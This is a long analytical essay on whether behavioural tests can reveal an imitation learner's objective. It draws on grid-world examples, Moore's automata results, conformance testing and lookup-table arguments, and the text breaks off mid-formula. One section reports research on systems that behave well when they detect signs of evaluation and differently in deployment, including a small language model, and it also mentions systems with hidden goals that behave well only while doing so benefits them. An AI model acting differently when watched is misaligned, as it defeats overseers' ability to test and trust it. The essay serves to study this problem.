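# Whether behavioural tests can show that an imitator represents its demonstrator's objective

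## What is being asked: imitators, objectives and representation

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system, the *imitator*, learns a task by copying an agent that can already do it, the *demonstrator*. The demonstrator may be a human driver, a strong chess program or route-planning software, and its actions usually serve some end. An imitator that copies those actions well enough will appear to serve the same end. The question is whether it does so in any further sense, and whether someone who can only watch its behaviour could ever find out.

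A *policy* is a complete rule for which action to take in each situation, including situations that nobody has ever tried. An *objective* is the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes. Engineers usually write an objective as a reward function, which attaches a number to each thing the agent can experience. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone ties it to a preference. A utility function that captures a well-behaved preference still captures it if we multiply every value by a positive number or add a constant, so two agents can share an objective and have quite different numbers inside them. Abel and Ho also recount a proof that some ways of sorting policies into good and bad have no matching reward function, at least if the reward may depend only on the latest state. It is therefore safer to treat the objective as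 the ranking and a reward function as one way of writing it down.

### What the training data leave out

In their survey of the field, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, separate two approaches. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's actions are roughly optimal for some unknown reward, and tries to recover that reward. Behavioural cloning skips the reward and learns a direct mapping from states to actions. The imitators at issue here come from behavioural cloning. Their training data are pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it, and training typically adjusts the policy π to make this sum small:

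−Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum shrinks as the imitator gives more probability to the demonstrator's actions, but it has no term for the purpose of those actions. ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon University with a single hidden layer of five units, was an early success of the method. It learned to drive a vehicle by mapping camera images to driving actions. Its examples paired images with actions and did not include the aim of staying on the road.

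Osa and colleagues note that some imitation methods supply a reward signal alongside the demonstrations, so the point holds strictly for behavioural cloning but not for all imitation methods. In behavioural cloning, if the demonstrator's objective were replaced with a different one that led to the same actions, the training data would be identical. The trained imitator would be identical too, provided the random choices in training were the same. The data therefore cannot give the imitator any information about which of the two objectives the demonstrator had.

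The imitator may still have an objective. Osa and colleagues advise engineers to look for the most compact description of the behaviour they want. Often that is a direct mapping, but for behaviour that involves deliberation and long-range planning, encoding the policy as the solution to a planning problem may be more compact. This advice is about how people should design systems, but a learning process that also favours compact solutions might arrive at an objective that nobody supplied.

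### Three programs that walk to the cheese

A mouse stands in one cell of an open 5 by 5 grid and a piece of cheese lies in another, which makes 25 × 24 = 600 possible situations. The demonstrator is a planner that compares routes to the cheese, picks a shortest one and takes the first step. In 400 of the situations, the cheese lies in a different row and column from the mouse, so two first steps are equally good. The planner always takes the sideways one. This rule for ties makes its policy a definite list of 600 moves, one for each situation.

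Here are three imitators.

- **A table.** It has 600 entries, one for each combination of mouse cell and cheese cell, and each entry holds a move. The program looks up the entry and makes the move.
- **A comparison rule.** If the cheese's column number is higher than the mouse's, go right; if it is lower, go left. If the columns match, compare the rows in the same way and go up or down.
- **A scoring program.** For each neighbouring cell it computes the distance to the cheese, counted in steps, and then it moves to the cell with the smallest distance. If two cells tie, it takes the sideways one.

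All three agree with the planner in all 600 situations. The scoring program agrees because every step changes the distance by exactly one, reducing it if the step is on a shortest path and increasing it if not. Which of the three represents the objective?

"Represents the objective" can mean several things, and only the strongest meaning considered here singles out the scoring program. In the weakest sense, information about the goal is present in the system. This is true of all three programs, since each takes in the cheese's cell, and the table uses that cell as half of the address of every entry. In a stronger sense, the system uses the information to choose its actions. This is also true of all three. If the cheese moves, for example, the table program goes to a different entry. In the strongest sense, the goal serves as a standard for ranking outcomes. Only the scoring program meets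 this condition, because only it compares possible outcomes. If its preferred move is blocked, it still has a second choice because it has already scored the other cells, whereas the table holds one move for each situation and no information about the alternatives.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, built their account on the ranking sense. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system meets that description depends on its internal structure rather than its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap, their example, keeps water in the bottle without running any search; its designer did the searching. They also distinguish a system's *behavioural objective*, which perfect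 inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour, from its *mesa-objective*, which its own search uses. The three grid programs have the same behavioural objective, but only the scoring program has a mesa-objective.

Not everyone would draw the line there. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that to have a goal is to be predictable as a thing with that goal, so he would have less reason to treat the three programs differently.

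### Criteria for representation

A researcher can read the code of the grid programs. In a neural network that has learned the same 600 moves, the researcher can inspect only the internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, and needs some test for what they represent. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria, each with an experiment: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

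For *information*, the experiment is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. Take the property to be the cheese's cell. Over the 600 situations the cheese is equally often in each of the 25 cells, so anyone who has not looked is uncertain by log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits. The mutual information between the cheese's cell *Z* and the activations *h* is

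*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

the uncertainty beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So a probe with an expected error of half a bit shows that the activations carry at least 4.1 bits about where the cheese is.

Carrying information is an easy condition to meet. The cheese's cell is part of the network's input, so almost any early layer will carry information about it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that if carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. They separate carrying information from three further properties: whether the information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A rat in a maze may carry detailed information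 about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food. The retina's signals carry very useful information about the identity of the object in view, but it needs a lot more processing before anything can act on it. A state may also carry useful information in a usable format without anything downstream using it.

Harding's criterion of *use* addresses that last case. The experimenter alters the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the cheese's cell, leaves the information about other properties as it was, and checks whether the network does worse. In the grid, a program given only the mouse's own cell could do no better than choose the most common move from there, so it would match the planner in at most two thirds of the situations. If the intervention removes all the network's information about the cheese, agreement should therefore fall from 600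 to 400 or lower. If agreement stays at 600, the network was getting the information from somewhere else. Preserving the information about other properties matters just as much, because an intervention that also scrambled the mouse's own position would produce wrong moves too, and the experimenter would attribute them to the loss of information about the cheese.

*Misrepresentation* is the least obvious of the three. Suppose a network's internal position for the cheese were mirrored, left for right. It would carry exactly as much information as an accurate one, since mirroring loses nothing, yet we would want to say that the network has the cheese in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues argue that when a person wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side, information alone gives no ground for calling this an error. Harding tests for misrepresentation by pushing the activations towards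 the true value and checking whether the output improves. A perfect imitator's output can't improve in the 600 situations, so the experimenter would have to cause an error first, say by altering the activations until the probes place the cheese in the wrong corner. The experimenter would then watch the mouse set off for that corner, and correct the activations.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks, not as a finished definition, and critics have challenged them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to keep it, using the example of a network that almost implements a small circuit for judging whether two inputs are the same. When the network gives a wrong label,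 it is natural to explain the mistake by saying that the network misrepresents two different inputs as the same. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which is a more serious problem here. The criteria can establish that a system represents the cheese's cell for this task, but nothing more general, and we expect an agent to carry an objective from one task to another.

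### Where the cheese is, and that it is to be reached

A larger gap, which does not depend on the details of the criteria, is that Harding's three tests establish that a system represents where the cheese is, but not that it represents the cheese as something to be reached. A fourth program could run away from the cheese by scoring the neighbouring cells and picking the one farthest from it. This program contains the cheese's cell, uses that information on every move, and could have the cell wrong. With the cheese's cell as the property, it passes all three tests, as the cheese-seeking programs do.

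Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the general point with a thermostat, which may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. Both are attitudes to a temperature, so finding a temperature encoded in the device would not show which attitude it belonged to. He adds that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

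A probe could not detect the aim directly from the 600 situations as they stand. The aim in every one is to reach the cheese, so the property never varies, its entropy is zero, and no activation can carry information about it. The tester would need a demonstrator whose aim changes, such as a planner that seeks the cheese when a lamp is on and avoids it when the lamp is off. An aim that never changes may instead be stored in the network's fixed weights. Chalmers allows for this, placing attitudes that are active at a given moment in the activations and standing attitudes in the weights.

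Some philosophers have tried to say what distinguishes a state that is an aim from one that is a piece of information. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, uses *directive* for states that shape what a system does, and asks when such a state counts as a representation. A state that always produces the same behaviour is only a trigger, like a spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract when it fires. A directive representation must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, as a state in the premotor cortex can bring about grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions. It must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome.

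By this test, each entry in the table is a trigger, and so is each branch of the comparison rule. But the cheese's coordinates, which the comparison rule holds in memory, seem to qualify as a directive representation, even though the rule never ranks anything. If they change slightly, the mouse ends up in a slightly different cell, and it gets there by going left, right, up or down as its position requires. So "has the goal inside it" has an intermediate sense, in which a state steers the system to an outcome without any comparison of outcomes. I use *objective representation* to mean an internal state that carries information about the objective and that the system uses to evaluate or select actions. The scoring program clearly has one. The comparison rule is a borderline case, but it clearly has a *general policy*, one that acts well in a wide range of new situations, since it works unchanged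 on a grid of any size.

### Three questions that come apart

Someone who wants to infer an imitator's objective from its behaviour has to get past three separate questions.

The *extrapolation question* is whether results on finitely many tests determine what the system does in untested situations. If the grid contains a wall, the planner walks round it, while the comparison rule may walk into it. An imitator's behaviour in the 600 open-grid situations does not show which it will do. Even testing all 600 does not establish how the system will behave in the open grid, unless one already knows that it keeps no memory of past trials. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment on a black box can exclude every hidden difference of this kind. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a version of the question, namely which actions an AI system might take after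 its environment changes, given what an observer cannot know about its model of the world.

The *mechanism question* is whether knowing a system's complete policy would be enough to determine how it produces its actions. The *content question* is which objective a system represents, if it represents one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the content question with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and they call for different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door or a red object that is not a door. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same problem about the mouse, asking whether it is after this piece of cheese or any piece, whether cream cheese would do, and whether its goal is really to stave off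 hunger.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the 600 situations are all there are and the system has no memory, a tester can learn the whole policy, but the mechanism could still be any of the three programs. If the tester instead knows from the designer that the system is a table, the complete policy would settle the mechanism question by fixing every entry, but 599 tests give no evidence about the last one. Content can stay open even when both the policy and the mechanism are known. A tester may have the scoring program's code and find that it measures distance to whatever object the input marks with the number 3. If in training that number always went with something yellow, smelly and made of cheese, the code does not settle which of these properties defines the program's objective. Conversely, if cheese is the only thing in the grid that an agent could want,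 then an imitator with an objective wants cheese, but this does not show whether the imitator has an objective.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call a belief *underdetermined* when the available evidence is not enough to settle what one should believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 did not buy six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry distinguishes several kinds of underdetermination, including the *contrastive* kind, where rival theories fit the same evidence, and the *holist* kind, where a prediction fails and it is unclear which of the assumptions behind it to give up. Either kind can be permanent, or transient, so that more evidence would help. According to the entry, treating them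 as one problem has often led to "considerable confusion and argumentation at cross-purposes."

The same thing happens with imitators. The three grid programs are a contrastive case. An observer limited to those 600 situations can never tell them apart, but someone who can inspect the code can. The red doors are also a contrastive case, but a test with a single blue door may settle it. When the mouse fails to reach the cheese, the problem is holist, because perhaps it does not want the cheese, or perhaps it cannot find the way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give that last difficulty as one reason for looking inside a system. Their other reason is that a system with the wrong goals might behave well only while doing so is to its advantage. The first problem is separating ability from motive.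 The second combines the content question, which goal the system has, with the extrapolation question, what it will do once good behaviour is no longer to its advantage. Internal evidence might help with one problem and not the other. For example, a probe that finds the goal's location is evidence about whether the agent knows where to go, but much weaker evidence about why it goes there.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that any agent that can handle a large enough family of multi-step goals "must contain" an accurate model of its environment. The paper separates this result from the mechanism question. "Contain" here means that an algorithm could work out the environment's dynamics from the policy alone, and it remains open how the agent represents the model, or whether it represents it at all. For example, an outsider with all the entries in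 the 600-entry table could reconstruct which cells lie to the left and right of which, even though no map is stored in the table. *Math for AI safety* adds that recovering the goal along with the model is impossible without further assumptions, because many pairings of a model with a goal fit the same behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their puzzles that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their case is sound. One measure they criticise scores a system by how well the hypothesis that it is optimising some utility function predicts its actions, so it must give the table, the comparison rule and the scoring program the same score. But their questions about cream cheese and hunger show only that it may be unsettled *which* goal the mouse has, when goals are described in enough detail. Unlike the table, the scoring program ranks outcomes, and this difference can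 be found whether or not anyone can say exactly what counts as cheese.

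## What a finite set of tests can settle about a black box

The three grid programs share one policy, which anyone can find by reading their code. But a tester of a trained imitator can observe only its actions, and only finitely many of them. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) gives the most general answer to the extrapolation question, whether those actions determine what the system does elsewhere.

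Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the tester supplies an input, which together with the machine's current state determines its output and its next state. (In Moore's own definition the output depends only on the state, but the argument works either way.) The tester can see the outputs but not the states. A state is whatever the machine carries over from one step to the next, so a grid imitator with no memory has a single state. It has 600 possible inputs, one for each placement of mouse and cheese, and four possible outputs. An imitator that remembers anything about earlier trials has more than one state.

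### A machine that counts its steps

Moore proved (Theorem 2) that for any machine and any experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would distinguish the two.

The proof shows how to build the second machine. If the original has *n* states and the experiment lasts *k* steps, the new machine has *k* + 1 copies of those states, numbered 0 to *k*, for a total of *n*(*k* + 1). It starts in copy 0. At each step it moves to the state that the original would have moved to, but in the next copy. Once it reaches copy *k*, it stays in that copy. It gives the same outputs as the original in copies 0 to *k* − 1 and different ones in copy *k*. The *k* steps of the experiment take place in copies 0 to *k* − 1, so every output matches, and the outputs first differ at step *k* + 1.

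If the original has 10 states and the experiment lasts 1,000 steps, the impostor has 10 × 1,001 = 10,010 states. The state count overstates the added complexity, because the impostor only adds a counter that runs up to 1,000. The original needs four bits of memory to record its current state, and the impostor needs fourteen. The counter advances whatever the inputs are, so the impostor also passes every other 1,000-step experiment, however well the inputs are chosen.

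For the mouse, *n* is 1. Testing all 600 situations one after another takes 600 steps, and a machine with 601 states could match the planner at every one of them and then always move away from the cheese.

It is reasonable to believe that nobody has trained a hidden counter into most imitators. But that is a belief about how the system was made, and the tester did not get it from the experiment. Moore's theorem shows that the tester needs some belief of this kind, so the useful question is how weak that belief can be.

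Unlike a bridge, software can be restarted or run in several copies. Restarting sets the impostor's counter back to zero, so the impostor still passes any number of runs if none is longer than *k* steps, but restarting does help with a different problem. Moore's Theorem 1 shows that in some machines, each pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no single run is guaranteed to show which state the machine started in. Take a box with three states, A, B and C, and two buttons. The left button lights a lamp if the box was in A, and the right button lights it if the box was in C. Either button then puts the box in state A. If the box starts in B, pressing the left button rules out A, but the tester can then no longer tell whether the box started in B or C. Pressing the right button first rules out C but leaves the same problem with A and B. With two copies in the same starting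 state, the tester can press the left button on one and the right button on the other, and so identify the starting state. In what follows, every test begins from a restart.

### Limiting the number of states

Moore also pointed out that complete identification can become possible if the tester knows the maximum number of states. If the machine has at most 50, for example, the impostor with 10,010 is ruled out. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* gives the simplest form of the reason, which is that in a machine with *r* states that all behave differently, an experiment of *r* − 1 inputs is enough to tell any two of them apart. A limit on the number of states therefore limits how many inputs are needed to reveal a difference. When the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can identify every such machine, although according to the same entry "a great part"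 of them can be identified.

In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently developed a practical method, now called the W-method, for testing a black box whose number of states is bounded. The tester wants to know whether the black box matches a specification, which is a machine that behaves as the black box should, on every possible sequence of inputs. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as having three parts. An opening sequence takes the specification to one of its states. The tester then applies up to *e* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *e* is the number of extra states that the black box might have. A closing sequence checks which state the machine has reached. If the black box passes all the tests and has at most *e* more states than the specification, it is equivalent to the specification on all of the infinitely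 many input sequences.

Their example is a machine that reads words made of *a* and *b* and accepts a word if its second-to-last letter is *a*. It needs four states to keep track of the last two letters. The empty word, *a*, *aa* and *ab* each lead to a different state. To tell the states apart, it is enough to check whether the machine accepts the word so far and whether it would accept that word with an *a* added to the end. For a black box with at most four states, the recipe produces 14 different words, none longer than four letters. If the box classifies these 14 words correctly, it will classify every word correctly.

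*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) summarises the proof in two steps. The opening sequences lead the black box to states that respond differently to the closing sequences, so it has at least as many states as the specification. That leaves at most *e* states to find. The shortest route from a known state to an undiscovered one passes only through other undiscovered states, so *e* arbitrary inputs are enough to reach them all. One further input then tries every transition out of every state, and the closing sequences check where each transition leads. Since the black box and the specification agree on every transition, their outputs match on inputs of any length.

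Those arbitrary inputs make the number of tests large. For a specification with *n* states and *m* possible inputs, and a black box with up to *e* extra states, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) puts the number of tests on the order of *n*² × *m*^(*e* + 1), and no method improves on this in the worst case. The worst case is a combination lock, an example Moore introduced. A lock gives the same response to every wrong sequence, so the only way to learn that no combination opens it is to try them all.

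The table below applies the recipe to the word machine and the mouse. For the mouse, the specification is the planner's policy, which has no memory, so a test is a series of trials with one more trial than there are extra states.

| Extra states allowed | Words to test for the four-state machine | Series of trials to test for the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 600 |
| 1 | 29 | 360,000 |
| 2 | 59 | 216 million |
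| 3 | 119 | about 130 billion |
| 10 | 15,359 | about 4 × 10³⁰ |

Three extra states amount to two bits of memory, and ruling out that much memory in the mouse would take about four years at a thousand tests a second.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, consider this a serious weakness of the whole approach. Each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states, so a tester usually cannot justify assuming that a black box has only a few more states than its specification. They limit depth instead, assuming that every state of the black box lies within *k* inputs of a state that the opening sequences reach, however many states there are. They prove that the W-method's existing tests cover this much larger class of machines. For the mouse, the 360,000 pairs of trials that rule out one extra state also rule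 out up to 600, provided each can be reached from the starting state in a single trial.

This is a real gain, and a limit on the depth of strange states is also more plausible than a limit on their number. A programming error that creates a thousand strange states will often put them within a step or two of normal operation. But the assumption rules out Moore's counting machine by definition, because its strange behaviour lies *k* steps deep, so it doesn't help a tester who is worried about that kind of machine.

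Knowledge of the machine's structure can reduce the number of tests further. Kruger and colleagues consider a coffee machine whose four inputs are a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. The tester starts with a model that wrongly says the machine cannot hold more than one euro. Inserting two coins and asking for coffee twice exposes the mistake, because the real machine serves the second cup. With two extra states allowed, the W-method needs 112 tests. Only 12 are needed if the tester assumes that the tea and espresso buttons do not lead to any new state and leaves them out of the arbitrary inputs in the middle of each test. Kruger and colleagues admit that nobody can check such an assumption from outside the box. They therefore mix several sets of tests that rest on different assumptions, and favour those that have already uncovered mistakes.

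### Estimating how often it fails

A tester who can't justify any limit on states or depth can settle for a weaker conclusion, about how often the system fails. Suppose someone draws 3,000 situations at random, restarts the system for each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass every test at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the system is that reliable, which would depend on how plausible that was beforehand. As a rule of thumb, a clean run of *N* tests bounds the failure rate at 3/*N*, so bounding it at one in a million takes three million tests.

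The calculation does not depend on the number of states or the size of the input space. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) relies on this to defend the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both. It compares testing with throwing darts at a board that has a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 random throws land in the red, the region is probably not small. Suppose a system has a general capacity if it gets at least half of all inputs right. A system without that capacity has a chance below e^(−*k*/16) of getting more than three quarters of *k* random inputs right, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A finite sample can therefore give very strong evidence of a general capacity, but it can't prove there are no exceptions.

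The exceptions may matter a great deal. Suppose there are 600 ways to place the mouse and cheese in the 5 by 5 grid, and each of the other 23 cells may or may not contain a wall. That gives 600 × 2²³ situations, or about 5 billion. An imitator that passes 3,000 random tests might still make the wrong move in 0.1% of these situations, or about 5 million. If those 5 million are scattered at random, the mouse will rarely go wrong. But they might be mostly mazes with one long winding corridor. Placing walls at random hardly ever produces such a maze, while a person designing mazes for a mouse may produce mostly these. The 0.1% bound applies only to situations drawn the way the tester drew them.

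### Systems that respond to signs of being tested

Moore's counting machine behaves well for its first *k* steps, which happen to be the test. A system could also respond to some visible feature that is present in tests and missing in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such systems. The theorem concerns hypotheses about what a system is like inside, including hypotheses about its objective. Each hypothesis θ fixes a policy

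π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*),

the probability that the system takes action *a* after a history *h*, given a signal *z* that correlates with whether an evaluation is going on.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes the system's behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- Some of the hypotheses under consideration describe policies that depend on the signal *z*.
- Two different hypotheses agree on every history the tester can observe, and disagree on some that the tester can't.

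Therefore, no behavioural test of this kind can separate those two hypotheses, because both assign the same probability to every possible set of results. The probability of any observable history is a product of factors for the tester's moves and the system's actions, averaged over the possible values of the signal. Each factor has the same value under both hypotheses, so the averages are also equal.

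The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If two hypotheses agree on everything the tester can see, it follows easily that the tester can't separate them, and the proof would work just as well without the signal. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and says explicitly that it is not a universal impossibility. The signal matters because it removes the usual remedy, which is to add any situation the tester is unsure about to the tests and see what happens. If the system responds to signs of testing, adding a situation to the tests may change what the system does in it.

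Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated 10 by 10 grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the safe bridge. In the deployment layouts, the guardrails are present only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. The other also aims to minimise its steps, and takes a shortcut through the lava whenever it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes each, their failure rates in the test layouts were 0.009% and 0.008% respectively. In deployment they were 0.024% and 48.381%. By the standard of a clean run of 3,000, both agents did extremely well in the tests, and the estimates of their failure rates were accurate for layouts with guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrated the effect in a small language model, whose behaviour when an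 evaluation was announced did not reveal how it behaved when none was.

A third kind of agent needs the guardrails to find its way and walks into the lava without them. It is fragile but has no additional objective. Santos-Grueiro points out that behaviour during the evaluation cannot distinguish this fragility from a policy that switches because it serves a different objective. This is a significant limit for the study of imitators, because a copied policy that fails outside its training conditions, which is a common problem in machine learning, could have the same test results as an imitator that has acquired an objective of its own.

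The same paper gives a bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let *I* be the information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in, assuming even odds, and let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

The square root makes this requirement demanding. To guarantee that no action is more than 0.1 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other, the tester must keep *I* below half a millionth of a nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Observations that always revealed the setting would carry 0.69 nats. *I* also includes every difference between the two settings, not only obvious ones such as a prompt that announces an evaluation. If tests contain harder problems than real use does, the system's observations carry information about which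 setting it is in. The test situations are drawn from the same distribution as real ones only when *I* is zero, and in that case the ordinary statistical bound applies to real use too.

### Tables too large to exist

A system can also have the right policy everywhere for what looks like the wrong reason. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this possibility in the preface to *Automata Studies*, the 1956 volume that contains Moore's paper. They imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a dictionary with a preset answer for every input it could receive. If the dictionary were good enough, they thought, the machine would meet Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary meaning of the word.

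Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up stored replies. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's side of the conversation is sensible, perhaps by asking what a particular person, Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. In a variant, the strings form a tree, with one stored reply to every remark the judge might make at each point. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

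The argument holds for a test of any fixed length, not just an hour, because there is a big enough table for each length. It also extends beyond conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses of limited precision, like a camera that records a grid of black and white dots, and such senses can deliver only finitely many different inputs in a finite time. A table could therefore control a robot in every situation a person might meet. So if a table can be any size, no behavioural test of a length fixed in advance can rule one out.

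If the judge chooses from only ten possible remarks at each turn, a tree that covers 50 turns has 10⁵⁰ branches. Block responds to the objection that such a table would be too large to build by amending the definition of intelligence he is attacking, so that it requires sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He thinks this amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how the machine works inside, which a test of behaviour can't check.

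Shieber replies that a test can check this condition, given a very weak assumption about physics. Block's machine has memorised its replies, so Shieber restates the condition as a limit on storage, which must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If English carries about one bit of information per character, a minute of talk at 200 words, or 1,000 characters, could go in roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰¹. Shieber estimates that a table filling the known universe would run out of replies in under a minute. A machine that can hold a sensible conversation for longer than that, on whatever the judge brings up, is not looking up its replies. Shieber claims only that this answers Block's argument. Some other argument might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

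Hector Levesque made a similar reply in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), with arithmetic in place of conversation. He was responding to John Searle, who had imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions without understanding a word. Levesque imagines a person who uses a book to add twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any book that could exist would therefore have to contain a method, and someone who had memorised the method would know how to add. Because the giant book is impossible, correct sums show that the person has a method, but they do not show which method it is. One person might add the units column first and carry into the tens, and another might keep a running total.

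Whether a lookup table can be ruled out by its size depends on how many situations the mouse can face. In the open 5 by 5 grid, the table has 600 entries, which is too few to rule it out. With walls allowed anywhere, there are 5 billion situations. Each move takes two bits to store, so the table occupies about 1.3 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. In a 10 by 10 grid with walls, there are 100 × 99 ways to place the mouse and cheese, and each of the other 98 cells can be open or walled. This makes 9,900 × 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10³³, situations. Even at one silicon atom per bit, the table would weigh nearly 300,000 tonnes.

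Suppose a tester has an imitator for the 10 by 10 grid and knows that the whole program occupies one gigabyte. A table of that size holds 4 billion moves. The mouse can reach the cheese in more than 10³² situations, even counting only those where the cheese is right next to it. If the tester draws solvable situations at random, a table compiled beforehand will practically never contain them, and the program would have to guess. If it guessed right half the time, its chance of passing 3,000 tests would be 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. So random tests together with a limit on size can exclude memorisation almost completely. The tester can therefore draw a conclusion about the inside of the system from its behaviour and the size of its program.

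The table could be compressed. Turning a layout upside down also turns its shortest routes upside down, so a program could store one layout from each mirrored pair and work out the routes for the other. That would only halve the table, though, and fitting it into a gigabyte would mean shrinking it by a factor of nearly 10²⁴. A program that exploited enough regularities to do that would no longer be a list of memorised cases in any ordinary sense. There is no sharp boundary between a memorised table and a rule, since the comparison rule for the open grid is, in a way, the table of 600 entries compressed into four branches.

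A limit on program size does not make the W-method usable either. A program with limited memory has a limited number of states, which is the kind of assumption that Moore's escape needs. But one kilobyte of working memory is 8,192 bits and allows 2^8192 states, far too many for the limit to be useful. Knowing a program's size helps to exclude mechanisms that need enormous storage, though a hidden exception may need hardly any. A counter that changes the mouse's behaviour after a thousand trials takes up only ten bits.

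The same is true of the difference between a general policy and an objective. An open grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has about 10¹² situations, and a table of moves for them would take up 250 gigabytes. The comparison rule and the scoring program each handle every situation and fit easily into a kilobyte. A tester who knows that the imitator is no larger than a kilobyte can rule out the table, but can't be certain whether the imitator is the comparison rule or the scoring program, the only one of the two that ranks outcomes.

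## Different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

The three grid programs show that knowing an imitator's complete policy does not always reveal the mechanism behind it, but they don't show how often this happens. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people mentally represent something they picture, such as a chessboard. Some thought the representation was like a picture, an array of points. Others thought it was a set of abstract statements, for example that the knight attacks the king. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural experiments could not settle the dispute, because almost any theory of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that predicts the same behaviour.

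### A representation and its processes

A claim about representation predicts almost nothing about behaviour by itself. If people store mental pictures, what they do will depend on how they make, alter and read them, which are the three kinds of process Anderson distinguishes. Every experiment therefore tests a representation together with the processes that act on it.

- **Encoding**, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation *I*.
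- **Transformation**, *T*, turns one internal representation into another.
- **Decoding**, *D*, turns an internal representation into a response.

Now take a second kind of representation. Let *f* be a translation from the first kind into the second that never gives two representations the same translation, and let *f*⁻¹ be a procedure that translates back. A rival theory can use the second kind of representation with these processes, where the rightmost operation comes first:

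*E\** = *f* · *E*,  *T\** = *f* · *T* · *f*⁻¹,  *D\** = *D* · *f*⁻¹

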